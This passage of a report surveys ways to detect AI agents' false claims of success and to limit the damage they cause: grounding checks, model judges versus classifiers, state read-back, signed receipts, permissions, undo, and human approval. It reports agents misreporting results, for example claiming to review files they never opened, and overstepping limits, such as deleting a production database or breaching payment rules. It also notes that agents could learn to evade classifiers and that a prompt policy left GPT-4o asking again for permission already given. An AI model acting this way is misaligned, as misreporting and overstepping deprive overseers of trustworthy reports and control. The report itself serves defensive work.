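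The grounding check can also miss an invented detail that appears beside a real one, because it rejects an answer only if none of the answer's main values appears in a tool result. For example, a message with the correct refund amount and a made-up reference number could pass. Checking every value separately would catch this, but it would probably also reject more correct answers, such as those with rounded or converted figures.

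### Model judges and text classifiers

Many companies have another language model read an agent's finished runs and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani compared such judges with simple text classifiers using AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

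Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on the customer-service runs, and none scored above 0.65. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. On AppWorld, where the test was to distinguish false successes from admitted failures, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier scored 0.95.

The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of the real outcome. People who write that they have processed a refund usually have, so such wording is reasonable evidence in ordinary text, but it is poor evidence when an agent uses the same words after a failure. Giving the judges the full task requirements didn't help, and removing the agent's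 closing message raised the best score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

The classifiers had an advantage because, unlike the judges, they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. The labels for false success in customer service also came partly from phrases in the closing messages, which were part of the classifiers' input. Those phrases probably don't explain the whole result, because a classifier without access to the closing message did almost as well, and the AppWorld labels didn't depend on wording. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better.

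Advani also reports that a classifier finds 72% of false successes if people review the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, while the best judge finds only 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false successes by flagging 10% of its runs. The AUROC comparison is unaffected because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

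If 70 of 1,000 runs in a familiar setting were false successes, the classifier's figures imply that it would flag 100 runs, catching 50 of the false successes and missing 20. The results would be worse in a new setting, because the classifier learns the vocabulary of a particular business. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored no higher than 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. An agent could also learn to avoid the telltale wording if its developers trained it against the classifier.

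### Reading back the recorded state

A checker with access to the system can check the agent's work directly instead of relying on what the agent says. In *StateAct* (2026), a second agent starts when the first one tries to finish. This checker receives the user's original request and can inspect the computer, but it doesn't see the first agent's conversation or its reasons for finishing, so a confident closing message can't influence it. If the task was to change a spreadsheet, the checker has to find the saved file and examine the cells. It can send the work back up to three times.

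Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested the effect of letting agents read back a system's state, using GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. In simulated systems, the tool sometimes reported success when the requested change was missing, or failure when the change was already there. Giving agents a way to verify the outcome reduced incorrect closing claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs, though the benefit varied greatly between models. Wang planted the faults deliberately, so the result doesn't show how many false reports such checks would prevent in ordinary work.

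Wang also explains why a better model can't always replace a better interface. After the $500 payment times out, the agent sees the same message whether or not the money has moved, so better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. The payment service has to report whether the payment went through or make a retry harmless, for instance by accepting an idempotency key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that reads the state before any retry and retries only if it can confirm that the change is missing. When faults were frequent, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% in a task that included a welcome message. The simulation was small, with two tasks, one model and 25 runs per condition. The researchers also told the unprotected agent to retry without checking,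 so the 72% is probably higher than it would be for a sensible agent.

Retrying helped little in a separate comparison. Agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, while those that checked and retried when necessary completed about 72%. The difference is too small to show that retrying does harm, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from checking.

Reading back state can still give the wrong answer. Some services show a change only after a delay, so a check made too early finds the old value and may lead the agent to repeat the change. A check that confirms only that an invoice record exists will miss a wrong amount. Even a thorough check shows only that the agent made the change it intended. In ThinkingBox, the agent that granted an insurance customer a third payment arrangement would have passed such a check, although the company's rules allowed only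 two.

### Receipts written by the harness

If another check isn't possible, the harness can at least keep a record that the model cannot alter. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that creates a signed receipt for every tool call, containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output. If an agent reports that a search returned five results but the receipt records three, comparing them reveals the mismatch. If the agent describes a call that never ran, the missing receipt reveals the false report.

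*Epistemic Guard* (2026) applies this idea before the user sees the reply. A separate process signs the receipts and distinguishes a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. Any claim to have changed something must match a receipt from the current turn. This would address the lost calls in Gurram's experiment, because the discarded actions would have had no receipts for completed calls.

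The audit by Smyth and colleagues offers some evidence that such records are useful, because logs alone were enough to show that agents had claimed to review files they never opened. But signing a receipt is easier than matching it to what an agent writes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid log can be attached to the wrong claim, so their receipts link the exact claim to its source and to the steps that produced it.

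A receipt also proves only that a tool returned something. The agent that used the `echo` command to print "Built successfully!" would have received a valid receipt, and so would an agent whose database returned an outdated balance.

### Permissions, separate test systems and undo

Some measures limit the damage even if every report is false. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent without permission to delete storage volumes could not have deleted PocketOS's database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. Progent can tighten the rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them.

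However, permissions don't prevent mistakes with permitted tools, as the errors in the Berlin radiology study show. For example, an agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still issue the wrong one.

A separate test system lets an agent make mistakes on a copy of the live system. There appears to be no controlled comparison of agents with and without one, so the evidence comes from individual cases. At PocketOS, the separation failed because the agent could reach credentials for the live system from the test system. A test system also doesn't protect the live system once somebody applies the agent's faulty change to it.

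Developers can plan in advance how to undo an agent's actions on a live system. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a hotel booking, and carries these actions out in reverse order if something fails. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. However, a sent email can't be unsent, and cancelling a booking may cost money.

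Restoring an agent to an earlier state can create new errors. If a harness returns an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent may pay again, because restoring its files doesn't reverse the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the system has to record which actions have already reached the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's text along with its environment, because if only the environment were restored, the agent could keep relying on statements about changes that no longer exist. It also keeps a memory of the earlier attempt.

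*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents' ability to recover from faults separately from their ability to do the original task, but only in simulated environments. The best evidence from real use still comes from the three databases that survived because there was a copy the agent could not reach. Even a good copy helps only if somebody discovers the damage before the copy expires, and a false report of success can delay that discovery.

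### Human approval

User approval helps only if the agent asks for it at the right time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that checks every tool call for missing information, unconfirmed assumptions about the system and lack of user approval. To check for approval, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorised that action. If not, the software blocks the call and identifies what is missing.

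In one test of software that blocks hazardous actions, seven models were run on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 in which the user had already given permission. Depending on the model, the software blocked between 87.5% and 90.8% of the hazardous actions and allowed between 75.0% and 91.7% of the authorised ones. The second range is imprecise because, with only 24 authorised scenarios, a different result in one changes a model's rate by about four percentage points.

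Putting the same policy only in the prompt had much less predictable effects. GPT-4o carried out 79.2% of the authorised actions without the policy but only 4.2% with it, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini carried out slightly more with the policy than without it.

The study shows that software can detect when approval is missing. No real person approved anything in it, so it doesn't show whether people would read the requests carefully or spot a wrong account number. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, experienced users turned manual approval off more often than new ones, which suggests that many users tire of approving each step. Approval also comes before the action, so it can't show whether the agent reports the result truthfully.

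### What each measure catches, misses and costs

| Measure | Failure caught | Failure missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of tool names and arguments | Invented tools and malformed arguments | Valid calls with the wrong content | Very little computing, plus an up-to-date tool list |
| Check of the environment | Missing files, packages and functions | Assumptions that the software can't extract or test | Usually milliseconds per call, plus new checks for each kind of tool |
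| Status flag | Results that the model can recognise as unusable | Plausible partial or outdated data | One extra line per answer, and an unknown number of false alarms |
| Four-stage monitor | Values found in no tool result, and wrong totals | False values that the tool returned | About six extra model calls per run |
| Model judge | Some false successes | Many confident false claims | A model call and about four seconds per run |
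| Text classifier | Most false successes in a familiar setting | Many false successes in a new setting | Labelled examples and human review of false alarms |
| Reading back the state | Changes that are missing or incomplete | Completed changes that broke a rule | An extra call and a custom check for each kind of action |
| Harness-written receipts | Claims about calls that never ran | False or meaningless tool results | Signing software and a way to match claims to receipts |
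| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the agent's role | Mistakes with permitted tools | Setup work, and some blocked legitimate actions |
| Separate test system | Mistakes made during testing | Damage through live credentials | A second system to maintain |
| Undo and backups | Reversible damage that somebody notices in time | Sent messages and unnoticed damage | Storage and recovery procedures |
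| Human approval | Actions that the user has not authorised | False reports after the action | Delays, and some refused legitimate actions |
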